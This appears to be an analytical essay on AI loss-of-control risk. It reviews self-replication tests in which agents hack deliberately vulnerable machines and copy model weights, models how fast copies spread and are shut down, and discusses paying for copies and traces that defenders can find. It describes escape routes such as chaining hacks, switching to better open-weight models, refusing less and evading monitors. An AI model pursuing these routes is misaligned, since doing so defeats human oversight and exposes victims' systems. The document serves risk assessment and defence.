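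Loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

The models scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

An average of sub-task scores is not the probability of completing a chain, so it does not assume that the sub-tasks are independent. An agent with perfect scores on four sub-tasks and zero on a fifth would average 80%, but it could not complete a chain that needs all five. Self-replication makes up only a sixth of the capability factor, so a model that could not replicate might still get a high capability score.

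Huang and colleagues multiply scores for motive, capability and evasion to get an index of risk, not a probability. They acknowledge that the index leaves out interactions between the three factors. If the scores were probabilities, multiplying them would treat the factors as independent.

The index treats capability as fixed. Suppose a model copies itself to a computer that its developer does not monitor. Evading the developer's monitor is then trivial, but the model's evasion score still comes from the original tests. More money or more copies would not change its capability score either.

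To check the index, Huang and colleagues ran the models through 400 simulated cases and counted how often a model took a specified harmful action without a monitor noticing. The correlation between a model's score and this failure rate was 0.84. This is good evidence that the index ranks models sensibly, but it does not test whether the scores are too high or too low, because halving them all would leave the correlation unchanged. Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of cases, although no model scored above 0.17. The prompts may explain much of this gap, because some gave the model a motive that the index counts as uncertain.

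### A test of the whole chain

For people to lose control of an AI system, the system would have to use several capabilities in sequence, over long periods and in real environments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the systems of the time could not do this. Three months later, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published an end-to-end test of replication.

The agent's task was to break into a second computer, copy a language model and its supporting software there, and start the model. The second computer had one easily exploited flaw and no defences. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The table leaves out runs in which the agent refused the task.

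| Agent | Model it copied | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |

The Claude and GPT agents could not access their own weights to copy themselves, so they copied an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

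Measuring the stages separately would have overestimated the success rate here. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the second computer in 64% of runs. In an earlier experiment by Pan and colleagues, which Air and colleagues describe, another Qwen model copied itself 70% of the time when the researchers gave it access to the target. Multiplying these rates predicts success in 45% of runs, but only 19% succeeded. The comparison is imperfect because the models and set-ups differed. Still, after breaking in by itself, Qwen3.5-122B finished the copying only 30% of the time, and the largest share of failures came when it handed the job to a second agent. A test that starts with the second half of the chain would not include that handover.

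Air and colleagues then used successful copies as the attackers in further rounds, each against a computer with a different flaw. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate was 19% in the first round, 9% in the second and 6% in the third. In the second round, the agent gained full control in 94% of runs, but copying after a break-in succeeded only about 10% of the time, down from 30%. One possible reason copying became less successful is that each new attacker had to work with whatever set-up the previous agent had left behind.

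A successful attack can leave a weaker attacker to continue. When Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds, it produces a copy of Qwen3.5-122B, which has to carry out the next round. Using Claude's 81% success rate for the first round and Qwen's rates for the second and third, the chance of completing all three is 0.4%. If Claude carried out every round at 81%, the chance would be 53%. The figure for the whole group would be higher than 0.4%, because the original agent could continue attacking for as long as it kept its own access.

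In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread through three more computers in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The four machines were in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. If each round had a 33% chance of success, such a chain would succeed 3.7% of the time, but one reported success is not enough to estimate the success rate.

Palisade's public simulator shows how far agents might spread if they did as well in the real world as in Palisade's tests, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains. That is a large assumption because the researchers deliberately made the target systems vulnerable, as Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also notes. GPT-6.2 Astra has since completed every run on AISI's much better defended range, so the easy targets are a weaker reason to doubt the assumption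 than they were in May. Neither test had defenders who could fight back.

### When copies outpace shutdowns

A system with a low success rate per target can still spread if each copy tries enough targets to produce, on average, more than one new copy before someone shuts it down. At a 19% success rate, a copy would need to try more than five targets on average, and at 6%, about 17.

In a birth-and-death model, suppose that each copy's next event is either starting a new copy, with probability 0.6, or being shut down, with probability 0.4, and that what happens to one copy has no effect on the others. Each copy then produces 1.5 new ones on average (0.6 divided by 0.4).

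Write q for the probability that one copy's line, meaning the copy and all its descendants, eventually dies out. If the next event is a shutdown, the line ends. If it is a new copy, there are two lines, and both must die out, which has probability q². Therefore:

q = 0.4 + 0.6q²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3. If every surviving copy has one event per round, the chance that the line has died out is 0.4 after one round, 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.496 after two and 0.548 after three. This chance keeps rising towards 2/3 but never passes it, so 2/3 is the right solution, and one copy's line survives indefinitely with probability 1/3.

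A system that starts with five copies dies out only if all five lines do. The chance of that is (2/3)⁵, or 13%, so the system survives with probability 87%.

| Chance that the next event is a new copy | 1 copy at the start | 5 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 or less | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.51 | 4% | 18% | 33% |
| 0.55 | 18% | 63% | 87% |
| 0.60 | 33% | 87% | 98% |

Defenders need to shut copies down at least as fast as new ones appear, but they don't need to stop every new copy. A modest improvement in defense can be enough to reach that rate.

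An analyst might split this process into two stages, growing from one copy to five and then surviving. A system that starts as one copy reaches five 38% of the time and then survives 87% of the time, which multiplies to the correct 33%. If the analyst estimated the second stage for the single copy the system started with, the answer would be 0.38 × 0.33, or 13%. That is too low by a factor of 2.6, because five copies are more likely to survive than one, even if none is more skilful.

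### Weaknesses that all the copies share

The 87% figure assumes that each copy survives or fails independently. Five copies are more likely to survive than one because a shutdown that catches one leaves the others running. But copies of one model have the same weights, and in Palisade's demonstration they also had the same software and instructions, so a method that works against one may work against all of them.

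Suppose there is a 20% chance that defenders find a method that removes every copy at once. The chance that at least one copy survives then falls from 33% to 27% if there is one copy and from 87% to 69% if there are five, and it can't exceed 80% however many there are. If defenders instead have a 5% chance of finding such a method each month, the system's chance of surviving is at most 54% over one year and 5% over five years, and it is certain to be removed eventually.

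Copies also share their circumstances. The 0.6 might be an average of 0.7 in a badly defended world and 0.5 in a well-defended one. If the two worlds are equally likely, five copies survive only 49% of the time, because in the well-defended world they all die out eventually. Starting with a hundred copies would raise this only to 50%.

Defenders may also respond more strongly as a system spreads. Suppose the chance of a new copy is 0.6 while there are fewer than ten copies, but falls to 0.4 once there are ten or more. The system then cannot grow without limit and must eventually die out, but this could take a long time, because each time it drops from ten copies to nine, it has only a 0.9% chance of reaching zero before it returns to ten. Defenders can therefore keep a system small much more easily than they can eliminate it.

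Whether defenders can disable all the copies at once depends on what the copies need to run. An agent that uses a company's hosted model stops when the company closes its account. Most of the successful copies in Palisade's test held the full model and needed nothing from outside after the transfer. Air and colleagues note that defenders would then have to disable every copy.

### Paying for more copies

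An AI system wouldn't pay rent on hacked computers, but few of them could run a capable model. Qwen3.5-122B ran on two specialised AI chips that cost far more than an ordinary office computer, and Palisade supplied suitable hardware for every copy. A system that couldn't find enough suitable machines to break into would have to pay for them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a copy costs $1,000 a month to run and earns $1,200. If the system spends all its profit on new copies, a group of 100 can add 20 in the first month, and the group doubles in about four months. A single copy needs five months to save enough to run a second copy for a month, and if it is shut down before then, no copies remain. If each copy earns only $900, the group shrinks once its savings run out.

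The copies can also run out of ways to earn money. If each costs $1,000 a month to run, and all the work or fraud they can find is worth $120,000 a month, it will support at most 120 copies. An estimate based on the earnings of the first few copies would therefore overstate how far the system can grow. The opposite mistake is to give "earns money", "obtains computers" and "runs more copies" one probability each, as if each happened once. A system that completes the cycle starts the next one with more money and more copies, so it has a higher chance of succeeding again.

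Defenders may find it easier to interrupt an AI system's spending than its earning, because money can come from many small jobs or crimes, while large amounts of computing power come from fewer sellers. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, suggest looking for unusual bills and patterns of purchases. But a system refused by one seller can try another, and a small group of copies might look like an ordinary small business.

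### More copies are not more skill

More copies help most at a stage where luck matters. If each copy has an independent 2% chance of passing a stage, there is a 64% chance that at least one of fifty copies will pass. But the 2% may instead be the chance that the model can do the task at all. If it can't, all fifty copies will fail, so adding copies leaves the chance at 2%. Testing one model on many similar tasks may not show which of these is true for the task that matters.

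Extra computing power can also allow longer attempts, which improved results on The Last Ones. Money might buy better tools, help from people, or access to a stronger model. An outside observer can mistake these gains for skill, but defenders can take them away by closing accounts or freezing funds.

A system can also become more likely to succeed by refusing less often, even if its skills stay the same. Qwen3.5-122B refused the task in 77 of Palisade's 124 runs. It succeeded in 7% of all runs, but in 19% of those in which it did not refuse. A copy that no longer refused could therefore spread much faster with the same abilities. In one of the simulations by Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 copied a model's weights and prepared to train the copy on harmful examples, which might make it refuse less often.

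Skill at one stage doesn't guarantee skill at another. Qwen3.6-35B gained full control of the target in 81% of its runs but produced a working copy in only 13%. Qwen3.6-27B gained full control in 58% and produced a working copy in 33%. A system that got better at breaking in might therefore spread no faster if copying remained the bottleneck.

### Exposure, shutdowns and rival systems

Each new machine an AI system acquires gives someone another chance to notice it. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 experts and identified 12 kinds of trace that an AI system outside human control might leave. They expected the most reliable trace to be network traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models. Signs of unexpected replication would also be very informative, but hard for outsiders to find unless regulators gave them access to private data.

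Bollinger and colleagues warned that this advantage may not last, because a system running entirely on local computers leaves fewer traces for outsiders to find. A coordinated response is also not guaranteed. The cloud companies that can see the traffic are not the organisations that currently watch for AI safety risks, and the researchers knew of no institution that combined the necessary evidence. If an early attempt became public, it could serve as a warning and speed up work on a coordinated response.

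METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) considers how such an attempt might begin inside an AI company. METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and information about how the companies used and monitored them. It defined a "rogue deployment" as a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents at the time could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make it very robust against security measures.

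In the birth-and-death model, METR's conclusion would mean that a first copy was plausible but that shutdowns would probably outpace new copies once people investigated. METR expected robustness to increase substantially within months, so its finding is not a reliable guide to December's models. It also acknowledged that its independence was limited. Companies could leave the exercise without an announcement, and METR withheld some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions.

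As capability rose, the largest developers made replication less prominent in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic removed replication in 2026 from the list of abilities that trigger stronger safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay releases.

Human helpers could undo much of what shutdowns achieve. The experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about criminals using AI agents than about agents acting alone. A criminal can supply the money, choose the targets and start again after every failure. In the model, at least one of ten separate launches that share no weakness survives 98% of the time, the same rate as for a system that starts with ten copies. Even a system whose copies disappear faster than they multiply can cause continuing harm if somebody keeps launching it.

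Competition from other AI systems also hinders an attacker's growth. The success rate of Anthropic's models in Palisade's test rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February. Anthropic's training produced that improvement. Copies of Claude Opus 4 that escaped in May would have had the same weights nine months later, while defenders could have used the newer model to find flaws and trace intrusions.

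But the copies could switch to new weights. Claude and GPT agents installed a model other than themselves, and an escaped system could do the same with a better open-weight model when one appeared. Qwen3.5-35B never completed a replication in 25 runs, but its successor of the same size completed one in 4 of 31 runs. An escaped system could gain that skill by downloading the successor, even if all its earlier attacks had failed.
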